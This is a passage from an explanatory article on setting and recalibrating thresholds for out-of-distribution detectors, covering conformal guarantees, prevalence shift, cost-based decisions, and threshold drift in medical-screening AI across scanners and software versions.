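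The formula also limits how strict a target can be for a given number of calibration inputs. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a 1 percent target needs at least 99 inputs and a 0.1 percent target needs at least 999. With fewer, the detector never flags anything. This limit becomes a problem when a method calibrates each class separately. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) describes one such method. It worked well with about 600 calibration images per class but collapsed on two datasets with fewer than 1,400 training images in total. The paper suggests that the p-values there were too coarse, since another score from the same network did much better.

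### From an average guarantee to one for this calibration set

Conformal p-values guarantee that the false-alarm rate is at most α on average over all the calibration sets that the builders might have drawn. The builders have only one set, and as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, the average guarantee alone does not ensure that the rate for a given set is close to the target. With 1,000 calibration inputs and a 5 percent target, the rate follows a Beta distribution across calibration sets, and nearly half of the sets give a rate above 5 percent.

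The builders can get a stronger guarantee for a single threshold by choosing a smaller k. They use the largest k at which the Beta distribution puts at least 95 percent of its probability below a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. With 1,000 calibration inputs this is 39, so the threshold is the 39th-highest score instead of the 50th. The average false-alarm rate drops to 3.9 percent, and the builders can be 95 percent confident that their own rate is below 5 percent. In the running example, the miss rate rises from about 25 to 27 percent. With 200 inputs, they would have to use the 5th-highest score, which lowers the average false-alarm rate to 2.5 percent, whereas with 10,000 they could keep it at 4.6 percent.

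That calculation works for one threshold chosen in advance. Choosing a threshold after looking at the whole ROC curve requires a bound that holds for every threshold at once. Bates and colleagues provide several such bounds. Each raises the measured false-alarm rates enough that, with a chosen level of confidence, the true rate is no higher than the raised rate at any threshold. Novello and colleagues call these raised rates the conformal FPR and compute them for detectors in the OpenOOD tests.

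At 99 percent confidence, the correction usually adds 2 to 3 points to the OOD-positive FPR95. On CIFAR-10 with near-OOD inputs, the rate rises from 34.5 to 36.7 percent for a nearest-neighbor detector and from 53.6 to 55.8 percent for the top-probability baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel. Novello and colleagues note that new detectors often beat old ones by less than a point of AUROC, while the correction to AUROC is 1 or 2 points. Such comparisons can still be informative, because detectors tested on the same ID images share much of their sampling error. The correction is more useful for certifying one detector's false-alarm rate, although it doesn't cover sampling error in the OOD data that set the threshold.

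A cruder bound, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, appears in many papers because it is so easy to compute. With confidence 1 − δ, the measured and true shares of scores below any cutoff differ by at most

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality to show how a threshold for detecting unsafe language-model outputs could be set from safe examples alone. For 1,000 calibration inputs and 95 percent confidence, the bound is 4.3 points, so a 5 percent target guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is below 9.3 percent. The Beta distribution puts the 95 percent limit at 6.2 percent for the same data. The DKW margin is wider because it is the same at every cutoff, including those near the middle of the distribution, where sampling error is greatest. Guaranteeing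 a 1-point margin with DKW takes about 18,400 inputs. With the Beta distribution, about 1,800 are enough to keep 95 percent of calibration sets within 1 point of a 5 percent target.

Bomatter and colleagues base their guarantee on the same inequality, which they have to apply to both statistics and to the combined score. With 5,000 calibration images and 95 percent confidence, their formula allows the false-alarm rate to exceed the target by almost 15 percentage points, although the actual rate in their experiment stayed close to the target. A bound this loose is still valid, but using it to choose a threshold sacrifices far more detections than necessary.

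### The assumption behind every guarantee

All these results assume that new ID inputs are **exchangeable** with the calibration set, meaning that shuffling the two together would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. It generally fails when the calibration pictures come from an old camera and the new inputs come from a new one, and collecting more calibration pictures from the old camera won't fix it.

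Bista and colleagues show that if the calibration and new ID distributions differ by at most ε in the probability they give to any event, the average false-alarm rate is at most α + ε. A difference of 5 percentage points could double a 5 percent rate. The bound is more useful as a warning than as a safeguard, because builders rarely know ε before the new inputs arrive. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) raises the same concern about differing distributions for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a language model's safeguards, because the harmless prompts in curated datasets can differ greatly from what real users write.

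A calibration set of 100 frames from each of 100 videos contains much less information than one of 10,000 unrelated pictures. For data in independent blocks, Balachandran uses an effective sample size of n² divided by the sum of the squared block lengths, which is only 100 here. In the worst case, where the frames in each video are practically identical, the standard deviation at a 5 percent target would be about 2 points instead of 0.2. It is safer to calibrate on a few frames from each of many videos, and to keep all frames from one video on the same side of the split between calibration and test data.

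The calibration set also has to be free of OOD inputs, which is hard to ensure when the set is drawn from unlabeled data collected during use. OOD inputs tend to have high scores, so they push the threshold up and the detector misses more of them.

### Why the miss rate stays open

None of these methods limits the miss rate, because the miss rate depends on OOD scores and the calibration set has none. With the threshold at 1.645, the detector in the running example misses 24.9 percent of the hard OOD dataset and 1.5 percent of the easy one. If the OOD scores had the same distribution as the ID scores, it would miss 95 percent. The ID data, the threshold and the 5 percent false-alarm rate are the same in all three cases.

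The miss rate can exceed 95 percent, as it did in the random-noise test by Liang and colleagues. Collecting more ID data makes the estimate of the false-alarm rate more precise but doesn't narrow the range of possible miss rates. Bomatter and colleagues state that controlling the miss rate requires some assumption about how OOD inputs differ from ID ones. Their own formula for the miss rate assumes a specific relationship between the two distributions.

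Builders with labeled OOD examples can instead use them to set a threshold that limits the miss rate. They sort the n OOD scores from lowest to highest, multiply the acceptable miss rate by n + 1, round down to get k, and flag every input that scores at or above the k-th lowest score. The same Beta distribution then describes the miss rate, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points for 200 examples and a 5 percent target. This guarantee holds only if future OOD inputs are exchangeable with the labeled examples.

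## When only the share of out-of-distribution inputs changes

In a pure prevalence shift, a fixed threshold keeps the same false-alarm rate and detection rate, because neither depends on π. But the numbers of false alarms and missed detections change, and so does the threshold that minimizes the total harm from these errors.

### Why the error rates stay the same

Most detectors score each input separately, so adding OOD inputs to a batch doesn't change the score of any ID input. The ROC curve and the AUROC therefore stay the same.

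Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, notes that this is exact for the underlying population but that measured curves still vary by chance. The variation is large when OOD inputs are rare. For example, a batch of 1,000 inputs with a 1 percent OOD share contains about 10 OOD inputs, so the measured detection rate has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) simulated many prevalences and found the AUROC mostly flat, with minor fluctuations where positives were extremely rare.

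In the same simulations, sensitivity and specificity changed with prevalence at a fixed probability cutoff of 0.5. This seems to contradict the rule for these two rates, but it probably happened because the models were trained on data with different prevalences. Williams shows that the class ratio in the training data adds a constant to a classifier's log odds, which is equivalent to moving the threshold. A frozen detector avoids this problem, but one retrained on recent inputs may not. In medicine, sensitivity and specificity also often differ between populations with different prevalences, typically because the kinds of patients differ.

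An exception is a detector whose scores depend on other inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) surveys detectors for networks of linked items, such as transactions that share an account. Some of these detectors mix each item's score with its neighbors' scores, so an ID item surrounded by OOD items can look unfamiliar. Others keep updating their reference examples from the test data. With either design, a higher OOD share can change the ID scores and therefore the false-alarm rate.

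### What changes at a fixed threshold

The table applies the threshold of 1.645 to 10,000 inputs at three OOD shares. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate.

| | π = 1% | π = 10% | π = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detections | 75 | 751 | 3,755 |
| Misses | 25 | 249 | 1,245 |
| False alarms | 495 | 450 | 250 |
| Flag rate | 5.7% | 12% | 40% |
| Precision | 13% | 63% | 94% |
| OOD inputs among those accepted | 0.3% | 2.8% | 21% |
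| Accuracy | 94.8% | 93.0% | 85.0% |
| F1 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| AUPR, OOD-positive | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

As the OOD share rises, accuracy falls while precision, F1 and AUPR rise, even though the detector treats every input exactly as before. Someone who tracked only one of these metrics would wrongly conclude that the detector was getting better or worse. Accuracy falls because the detector gets 95 percent of ID inputs right but only 75.1 percent of OOD inputs, and accuracy is the average of these two rates, weighted by each group's share of the inputs.

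Precision is easiest to follow in terms of odds:

odds that a flagged input is OOD = π/(1 − π) × detection rate/false-alarm rate

The second factor is 75.1/5, or about 15, at every OOD share. At π = 1 percent, the odds before the flag are 1 to 99, so the odds after it are 15 to 99, giving a precision of 13 percent. The formula also converts a precision measured at one share into the precision to expect at another. Williams tested this with a simple classifier on simulated data. After rescaling by the formula, the precision-recall curve from 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives closely matched the curve measured with 500 positives.

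Reviewers who have to check every flag may care about precision. To keep it at 63 percent when the OOD share falls from 10 to 1 percent, they would have to raise the threshold to 2.71, which cuts the detection rate from 75 to 56 percent. People who rely on the model's accepted answers care about the OOD inputs that the detector misses. At π = 50 percent and the original threshold, nearly every flagged input is OOD, but so are a fifth of the inputs the detector accepts.

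### The shares built into common metrics

Hendrycks and colleagues used one OOD input for every five ID inputs in their outlier-exposure experiments, so π was 17 percent. Random guessing gives an AUPR equal to π, so it would score 17 percent in those experiments. It would score about 50 percent in tests with equal numbers of ID and OOD images, such as many of those by Liang and colleagues.

Both papers tested the top-probability baseline on CIFAR-100 classifiers. Hendrycks and colleagues report an average AUROC of 73.1 percent and an average AUPR of 30.1 percent. On one OOD dataset, Liang and colleagues report a similar AUROC, 72.2 percent, but an AUPR of 70.8 percent. The networks and OOD datasets differ, but because the AUROCs are so close, the difference in OOD share probably explains most of the gap in AUPR.

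In the medical benchmarks of Gutbrod and colleagues, OOD images often greatly outnumber ID ones, which raises the AUPR with OOD as the positive class and lowers it with ID as the positive class. They combine the two AUPRs in a harmonic mean, which still depends on π because both AUPRs do. Cai and colleagues address this dependence more directly by reporting the metric separately at each OOD share they test.

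Some papers recommend the AUPR because it takes prevalence into account. McDermott and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reply that whether this is desirable depends on the context. For OOD detection, it is useful if the share of OOD inputs in the test set is close to the share expected in use. Otherwise, the AUPR measures performance on a mixture that the detector is unlikely to encounter.

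Liang and colleagues defined "detection error" as half the false-alarm rate plus half the miss rate at the threshold that accepts 95 percent of ID inputs, which assumes equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs. For the running example it is 15 percent, but the detector gets only 5.2 percent of inputs wrong at π = 1 percent and 7 percent at π = 10 percent.

*Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still assumes equal shares and takes the lowest error over all thresholds. In the running example, the lowest error is 14.6 percent, at a threshold of 1.42. At π = 1 percent, the same threshold would misclassify 7.9 percent of inputs, while a detector that never flagged anything would misclassify 1 percent.

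### Why the best threshold moves

To take account of how harmful each kind of error is, let c_miss be the cost of a miss and c_FA the cost of a false alarm. The average cost per input is then

expected cost = (1 − π) × c_FA × false-alarm rate + π × c_miss × miss rate

Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, argues for this measure over accuracy, F-scores and several others. An evaluator can measure the error rates on a test set and set π to the share expected in use, without resampling the data. F-scores don't separate error rates from class shares as cleanly. Ferrer likens comparing F-scores across datasets with different class shares to comparing accuracy with balanced accuracy, which weights every class equally.

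The best decision for a single input x follows from the two ways of being wrong. Accepting x costs c_miss if it is OOD, and flagging it costs c_FA if it is ID. The probabilities of those two cases are proportional to π · P_OOD(x) and (1 − π) · P_ID(x), so flagging is cheaper when

P_OOD(x)/P_ID(x) > [(1 − π)/π] × [c_FA/c_miss]

The left side, called the likelihood ratio, measures how much more typical x is of OOD inputs than of ID inputs. Only the right side depends on π. It rises when OOD inputs become rarer, so the detector needs stronger evidence to justify a flag. A tenfold drop in the odds π/(1 − π) has the same effect as a tenfold drop in the penalty for a miss.

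*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar rule with the cutoff c₁/c₂ and no π, because its costs multiply the two error rates instead of the errors in a batch. Before per-error costs are used in that rule, the cost of a false alarm needs to be multiplied by (1 − π) and the cost of a miss by π. Suppose a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 10, and these costs are used without that conversion. The cutoff is then 0.1. Every possible score in the running example has a likelihood ratio above 0.1, so the detector would flag everything, whatever the OOD share. At π = 1 percent, this costs 0.99 per input, about ten times as much as never flagging anything.

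The next table compares fixed thresholds at this cost ratio, with the cost of a false alarm set to 1. The threshold of 2.326 has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent and a miss rate of 36.8 percent.

| Cost per input | π = 1% | π = 10% | π = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never flag | 0.10 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Flag everything | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Threshold 1.645 | 0.074 | 0.29 | 1.27 |
| Threshold 2.326 | 0.047 | 0.38 | 1.85 |
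| Best threshold | 2.46 | 1.36 | flag everything |
| Cost at the best threshold | 0.046 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

The stricter threshold (2.326) gives a lower loss than the looser one (1.645) when 1 percent of inputs are OOD, and a higher loss when 10 percent are. Their losses are equal at an OOD share of about 3 percent. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) makes the general point that no operating point is ideal at every prevalence. Here, though, builders who know the OOD share only roughly don't lose much at the lower shares, because the better of these two thresholds is almost as good as the best possible one at both 1 and 10 percent.

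When 50 percent of inputs are out-of-distribution, both thresholds have a higher expected cost than flagging everything. Ferrer recommends dividing the expected cost by that of the better constant policy, either flagging everything or flagging nothing, so a result above 1 means the system is worse than using no detector. The threshold of 1.645 scores 0.74 at π = 1 percent, 0.33 at 10 percent and 2.5 at 50 percent. The detector's AUROC of 0.91 does not reflect these differences.

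Whether builders need to move the threshold depends on what the system is required to achieve. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, compare three ways of specifying a system that can refuse to answer. If the requirement is a limit on each error rate, the best rule doesn't depend on π, which is useful when π is unknown. The best rule does depend on π if the requirement is the lowest total cost or a minimum precision, which they define as the share of accepted inputs that are ID.

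Their loss-based rule also accounts for the classifier's own mistakes, because flagging an ID input does less harm if the classifier would have got it wrong anyway. The rule multiplies the likelihood ratio by the loss assigned to a miss and by π/(1 − π), then adds the classifier's expected loss on the input. As OOD inputs become rarer, the weight on the likelihood ratio shrinks, and the best system comes to flag mainly ID inputs that are hard to classify. A test that counts every flagged ID input as an equally bad false alarm doesn't measure the benefit of catching the classifier's mistakes.

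### Moving the threshold or changing the probabilities

If a detector gives calibrated probabilities, the cost rule is to flag an input when its probability of being OOD exceeds c_FA/(c_FA + c_miss), which is 1/11, or 9 percent, at the ten-to-one cost ratio. This cutoff doesn't depend on π, but the probabilities do. In the running example, an input that scores 1.645 has a 61 percent chance of being OOD when π is 50 percent, 15 percent when π is 10 percent and 1.5 percent when π is 1 percent. The detector should therefore flag it in the first two cases and accept it in the third.

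Builders can either update the probabilities or leave them alone and move the cutoff. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, illustrates the second approach with a classifier trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives but used where positives outnumber negatives four to one. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the cutoff should drop from 0.5 to 0.2. This adjustment works only if the original probabilities were calibrated. A softmax probability usually isn't a calibrated probability that an input is OOD, because it estimates which familiar class the input belongs to.

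Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured what happens when builders don't make this adjustment. They used 30 medical image classification tasks, 24 of them with two classes, and simulated deployment data with class ratios from 1:1 to 10:1. They changed the class proportions but kept the kinds of image the same, to separate the effect of the prevalence shift from the effects of other changes, such as a new scanner.

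The calibration error grew as the class shares moved further from those in the development data. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides a classifier's raw outputs by one number, wasn't enough, because it can make probabilities more or less extreme but can't shift them all toward the class that has become more common. Cutoffs tuned on the development data also failed to transfer. For instance, the cutoff with the best F1 at one class ratio wasn't the best at another. Recalibrating for the new shares and then deciding by the resulting probabilities lowered the expected cost by 25 percent on average, compared with deciding without recalibration.

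Their workflow has five steps:

1. **Estimate the class shares in deployment**, for example from medical records or studies of how common the disease is.
2. **Recalibrate the scores for those shares.** For two classes, a weighted affine recalibration multiplies the classifier's log odds by one number and adds another. The builders fit both numbers on labeled development data, with each class weighted by its deployment share divided by its development share.
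3. **Choose a metric that uses the deployment shares**, preferably the expected cost.
4. **Choose the decision with the lowest expected cost** according to the recalibrated probabilities.
5. **Validate the result** on data from the place of deployment.

The workflow is easy to apply because its first four steps need no labeled images from the new hospital. If the classifier was well calibrated at equal shares, adjusting it to π = 1 percent mostly means subtracting ln 99, or about 4.6, from the log odds. But the 25 percent saving is an average over simulated shifts with known shares, so a hospital with a poor estimate of its own prevalence might save less. The method also assumes that images of each class look the same in both places, and the fifth step is partly meant to catch cases where they don't.

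How much of this workflow applies to OOD detection depends on whether the builders have representative OOD examples. A digital assistant's builders can collect and label real unsupported requests. They then have an ordinary two-class problem and can follow all five steps, as long as future unsupported requests resemble the collected ones.

Without OOD examples, the second and fourth steps are impossible, because both require OOD scores. The third is still partly possible. Evaluators can measure the false-alarm rate on ID data and calculate how many false alarms to expect at each OOD share. For misses, they can only try assumed rates and see whether their choice of threshold would change. The first and fifth steps still make sense, but estimating π is harder when the OOD inputs could be anything, and validation requires people to check inputs the detector accepted as well as those it flagged.

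### A detection challenge at 100 to 1

Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues organized the RARE25 challenge, which tested medical classifiers at a realistic prevalence (*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, 2026). The challenge focused on Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that occasionally leads to cancer. Patients have regular camera examinations, and few of the images show neoplasia, the abnormal growth that doctors want to catch early. Because neoplasia is a known disease with labeled examples, detecting it corresponds to the easier case of OOD detection.

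The organizers released 2,937 normal training images and 158 with neoplasia. The hidden test set had 23,176 normal images and 3,232 with neoplasia, a prevalence of 12 percent. To reach a more realistic ratio, they drew 1,000 resampled test sets, each with all the normal images and one neoplasia image for every 100 normal ones. Keeping all the normal images means estimates of the false-alarm rate stay precise, and resampling the neoplasia images shows how much the results depend on which few are present. The main metric was precision at a detection rate of 90 percent.

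Eleven teams from seven countries completed the test. The winner's precision was 32 percent on the full test set but 3.5 percent with 100 negatives for every positive, or about 28 false alarms per correct detection. The change in prevalence explains almost all of this drop. At a detection rate of 90 percent, a precision of 32 percent on the full set implies a false-alarm rate of about 27 percent. With these two rates, the odds formula gives a precision of 3.3 percent at 100 to 1, close to the reported median. Jaspers and colleagues write that performance degraded under realistic prevalence, but the classifier's ability to tell the two groups apart did not degrade. The false-alarm rate was already high on the full test set, where the large number of positives made it less obvious.

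The resampling also changed which team came first on AUPR. On the full set, the winner of the main ranking had the highest value, 0.822. At 100 to 1, another team led with a median of 0.532, although every classifier gave each image the same score as before. When positives are rare, even a small false-alarm rate greatly lowers precision, so AUPR depends mostly on detections made with almost no false alarms. When precision is measured at a fixed detection rate instead, the team with the lowest false-alarm rate has the highest precision at any prevalence. The same team led on this metric in both versions of the test, but it came first in only 60 percent of the resampled sets.

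Only two teams in RARE25 explicitly recalibrated their outputs after training. The winner was one of them and used an affine recalibration for the expected ratio of 1 to 100, citing later work by Godau and colleagues. This probably didn't help it win, because an affine map with a positive slope leaves the order of the images unchanged, and all three of the challenge's metrics depend only on that order. The metrics don't require teams to choose a threshold in advance, so the results show how well the classifiers could separate the images, but not whether the teams could have chosen a threshold that works in a clinic.

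None of the teams used anomaly detection trained only on normal images, an approach Jaspers and colleagues call promising because it doesn't depend on scarce positive examples. It could produce a better score, especially for unusual growths, but the odds formula would still apply. With 100 negatives for every positive and a detection rate of 90 percent, any detector needs a false-alarm rate no higher than 0.9 percent for at least half of its flags to be right.

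The team that led the challenge on AUPR at 100 to 1 had an average AUROC of 0.95 in cross-validation on its training data, but only 0.77 on a separate development set. A change in the share of positives alone would have left the AUROC about the same, so it can't explain the drop. The team attributed the drop to differences in imaging conditions and between medical centers, which change the images.

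## How thresholds drifted in medical screening

A change in imaging equipment can lower a detector's AUROC, or it can move the operating point and leave the AUROC unchanged. Suppose a new scanner added 0.5 to every score in the running example. The order of the scores would stay the same, so the AUROC would remain 0.91. But the fixed threshold of 1.645 would flag 12.6 percent of ID inputs instead of 5 percent, and 82.3 percent of OOD inputs instead of 75.1 percent. Raising the threshold by 0.5 would restore the original rates. Real equipment rarely shifts every score by the same amount, but several screening programs have measured something close to this.

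### A mammography system in London

In England, two readers examine each mammogram (breast X-ray), and a panel arbitrates when they disagree. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a Google AI system could replace the second reader. They first ran it on 115,973 women's mammograms from five screening services, mostly from 2015 and 2016. Each service had its own threshold, chosen using other women's mammograms. The AI called back 6.5 percent of women, one percentage point more than the first human reader.

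Between November 2023 and February 2024, the team ran the system at two of these services, which cover 12 sites in London. The AI scored 9,266 cases silently, so its output did not affect anyone's care. The starting thresholds came from the older data. After about two weeks, the team reviewed the call-back rates and reset both thresholds.

| Call-back rate | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, starting threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
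| First reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI, after the reset | 6.7% | 10% |
| First reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

At the starting thresholds, the AI called back two to three times as many women as the first reader did. Its ranking hardly changed. Kelly and colleagues applied the same definition of cancer to the old and new data and found a per-breast AUROC of 0.98 in both. The new data contained only 73 cancers, too few to rule out a small change in ranking but enough to reveal a large one.

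Sampling error is an unlikely cause. According to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, a companion study, the developer used 10,000 cases from each center to choose that center's threshold. With that many cases, sampling error in a call-back rate of 6 or 7 percent is about a quarter of a percentage point. If the London thresholds were chosen using a similar number of cases, chance can't explain a rise of about five points.

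Kelly and colleagues point instead to the eight years between the data used to set the thresholds and the deployment, during which scanners changed. In the older data, the AI called back 10.9 percent of women scanned on the Selenia Dimensions, a newer Hologic scanner, and 6.3 percent of those scanned on Hologic's older Lorad Selenia. If most of the London scanners in 2023 were newer ones, that alone could explain most of the rise. But the comparison wasn't controlled. Only 4,692 women were scanned on the newer model, and they may have differed from the others in ways that affect the score.

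Human readers were also calling back a smaller share of cases, especially at the second service, which widened the gap between reader and AI without any change in the AI's scores. Case mix, the third possible cause, can't have affected the call-back rate much. Cancer was more common after the reset than before it, but cancers made up only 0.79 percent of all cases, so even a doubling would have added less than a percentage point.

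### Call-back rate as a stand-in for the false-alarm rate

Two weeks into the deployment, nobody knew which of the women had cancer, so the team couldn't measure sensitivity or specificity. It used the call-back rate instead and set two limits. The AI's call-back rate should exceed the first reader's by no more than 2 percentage points. To protect the arbitration panel's time, the predicted number of cases going to arbitration should also stay below 2.5 times the number with two human readers. In a simulation on the older data, replacing the second reader with the AI cut human reads before arbitration by 46 percent but raised arbitration reads by 60 percent.

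The call-back rate works as a proxy for the false-alarm rate here because cancer is rare. At the first service, 0.71 percent of women turned out to have cancer. By the flag-rate formula, a call-back rate of 11.3 percent means a false-alarm rate between 10.7 and 11.4 percent, whether the AI caught all the cancers or none. For the same reason, the call-back rate contains almost no information about misses. It becomes harder to interpret where the OOD share is large or unstable.

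The reset worked better at one service than at the other. The AI's new rate was exactly 2 points above the first reader's at the first service, but 5.3 points above at the second, well outside the limit. Even if the team had set the second service's threshold to give the highest rate the rule allowed, 7.3 percent on the first weeks' data, sampling error would explain a later deviation of about a point, but not a rate of 10 percent. Either the scores had moved again or different women were attending. Kelly and colleagues found marked variation from week to week. They also plotted what the starting threshold would have flagged in the later weeks, a useful check because it separates the effect of the reset from changes in the women screened.

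The two services together screened a little over 1,000 women a week, of whom about nine had cancer. That is enough data to notice a doubling of the call-back rate within a week or two, but noticing a moderate fall in the detection rate would take many months.

### A threshold for each scanner

Scores can differ between scanners used at the same time. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial AI on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss program with three scanner models. The AI scores each mammogram from 0 to 100. The median score was 10 on the Siemens scanner, 8 on the GE scanner and 3 on the Philips scanner. After adjustment for age, breast density and a few other characteristics, the average Philips score was still about 10 points below the other two, so differences between the women probably don't explain the gap.

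Blum and colleagues then looked for the thresholds with the highest Youden index (the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate), both for all scanners together and for each scanner separately. Each pair in the table lists the figure for the shared threshold first and the figure for the scanner's own threshold second.

| | Siemens | GE | Philips | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 74 | 21 | 35 | 130 |
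| Threshold | 23 / 37 | 23 / 30 | 23 / 16 | |
| Flagged | 23.5% / 12.9% | 22.7% / 17.2% | 5.0% / 8.4% | 18.6% / 12.7% |
| Detection rate | 90.5% / 87.8% | 90.5% / 90.5% | 65.7% / 77.1% | 83.8% / 85.4% |
| False-alarm rate | 23.1% / 12.4% | 22.4% / 16.9% | 4.6% / 8.0% | 18.2% / 12.3% |

The shared threshold was too low for two of the scanners and too high for the Philips scanner, where the AI missed 12 of 35 cancers. The overall detection rate of 83.8 percent did not show this problem. Using a separate threshold for each scanner cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third.

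The exact thresholds are less reliable than the general finding. Siemens and GE mammograms had similar scores, and the shared threshold flagged nearly the same percentage of each, so the difference between 37 and 30 may reflect which 21 cancers happened to be in the GE data. There were too few cancers to choose the thresholds on one half of the data and test them on the other. Part of the saving came from accepting a slightly lower detection rate on the Siemens scanner. The Youden index gives the two error rates equal weight, which, with 130 cancers among 22,673 mammograms, amounts to treating a missed cancer as about 173 times as harmful as a false alarm. A program that weighed these harms differently would want different thresholds.

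Moving the threshold wasn't enough on the Philips scanner. With a threshold set for that scanner, the AI detected 77.1 percent of the cancers at a false-alarm rate of 8 percent, while the program's human readers detected 94.3 percent at 3.1 percent. The comparison favors the readers because they found most of the known cancers, but the gap is wide. Blum and colleagues suspect that the AI was trained on too few images from this scanner, and they suggest that programs may have to stop using an AI on some devices.

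In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) tested three AI systems on Swedish mammograms. For each system, they set a threshold on images from one scanner maker, aiming to match the radiologists' cancer detection rate, and applied it to the other maker's images. Thresholds set on GE images raised the false-alarm rate on Philips images by 63 to 442 percent, compared with thresholds set on Philips images. Thresholds set on Philips images lowered false alarms on GE images by 39 to 78 percent, but also lowered the cancer detection rate by 13 to 33 percent. The systems ranked Philips images more accurately than GE ones, so the extra false alarms don't mean that Philips scanners are generally bad for AI. The size of the error depends on the combination of AI and scanner, so a screening program has to measure it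 for its own equipment.

In the same study, calibrating on recent cancers and old healthy mammograms produced thresholds that raised the false-alarm rate by 87 to 130 percent, mainly because scanners and their software had changed in between. Calibrating an OOD detector with ID examples from one source and OOD examples from another carries a similar risk.

### When only the software changes

A software upgrade can have the same effect as a new scanner. In Aberdeen's breast screening service, the call-back rate of an AI product called Mia roughly tripled after a routine upgrade to the mammography machines' software, although nobody had changed the AI. Four machines received the upgrade at different times, and Mia's rate jumped on each machine when it was upgraded, while the human readers' call-back rate stayed about the same. The timing makes another cause unlikely.

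de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, later used Mia in the same service on 10,889 women, and paused all changes to the machines for the duration. The vendor recommended recalibrating first. Time and governance constraints ruled that out, so the team reused thresholds from earlier local data. The AI called back 14.6 percent of women, compared with 13.0 percent in the earlier data. With this many women, the difference is too large for sampling error alone. de Vries and colleagues suggest natural variation or a change in the machines' software before the study began. The drift was small, and freezing the equipment probably helped, but a clinic can't postpone upgrades forever.

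Updates to the AI itself can be just as disruptive. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, compared two versions of a program that scores chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. The X-rays came from 2,708 people in a screening campaign in Ho Chi Minh City, 280 of whom had tested positive on a molecular sputum test. The newer version ranked people slightly better (AUROC 0.78 versus 0.76), but it also gave much higher scores. The median score among people who tested negative rose from 0.29 to 0.57.

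| | Old version | New version, old threshold | New version, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.217 | 0.217 | 0.480 |
| Sensitivity | 90.4% | 96.4% | 90.4% |
| Specificity | 45.8% | 23.1% | 43.2% |
| People sent for a sputum test | 1,568 | 2,138 | 1,633 |

A program that installed the update and kept its threshold would have run 570 more sputum tests to find 17 more cases. With the new threshold, the two versions performed about equally well, because the gain in AUROC came mostly at sensitivities between 25 and 75 percent, which are too low for tuberculosis screening.

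The specificities are low partly because most people got a sputum test only if a radiologist had already judged their X-ray abnormal, so the data include few clearly normal X-rays. An ordinary screening population would produce fewer false alarms. This selection affects both versions and doesn't explain the jump between them. Codlin and colleagues add that developers have given screening programs little guidance on how scores change from version to version. A program may therefore learn of the change only when its laboratory is overwhelmed.

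Some updates leave the operating point roughly where it was. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran two versions of the mammography AI Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The older version gave 10.1 percent of them the top score of 10, and the newer one gave it to 10.7 percent. The share of screen-detected cancers with the top score rose from 87.1 to 93.5 percent. In the newer version, each of the ten scores covers between 9 and 11 percent of examinations, which suggests that the vendor bases scores on rank in a reference population instead of using the model's raw output. If so, a cutoff at the top score would keep roughly the same flag rate as long as local women resemble that population. All the mammograms came from one model of scanner, so the study doesn't show whether the scores would hold steady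 across devices.

A stable flag rate can also hide changes in who gets flagged. Larsen and colleagues looked at 200 interval cancers, which are cancers found between screenings. With the update, 23 of the women with these cancers moved into the top group and 24 moved out, so the total barely changed.

### Why error rates vary with who is screened

Statistics courses for doctors usually teach that sensitivity and specificity are properties of the test, and that only the predictive values depend on prevalence. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, a tutorial, calls the two rates "inherently stable" for practical purposes, although it notes that study design and population can indirectly affect them. The reasoning is the same as for a pure prevalence shift.

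The argument is correct if the sick and healthy people who arrive are of the same kinds as before. Godau and colleagues could guarantee this in their simulations by changing only the class proportions, but clinics can't. Whatever makes a disease more common in one place than another usually also changes which sick and healthy people turn up. Medical researchers call the result a **spectrum effect**.

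The false-alarm rate is an average over the kinds of healthy people in the batch:

false-alarm rate = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Here w₁ is the fraction of healthy people who belong to the first kind, and f₁ is the false-alarm rate for that kind. The average false-alarm rate can change even if the rate for each kind stays the same.

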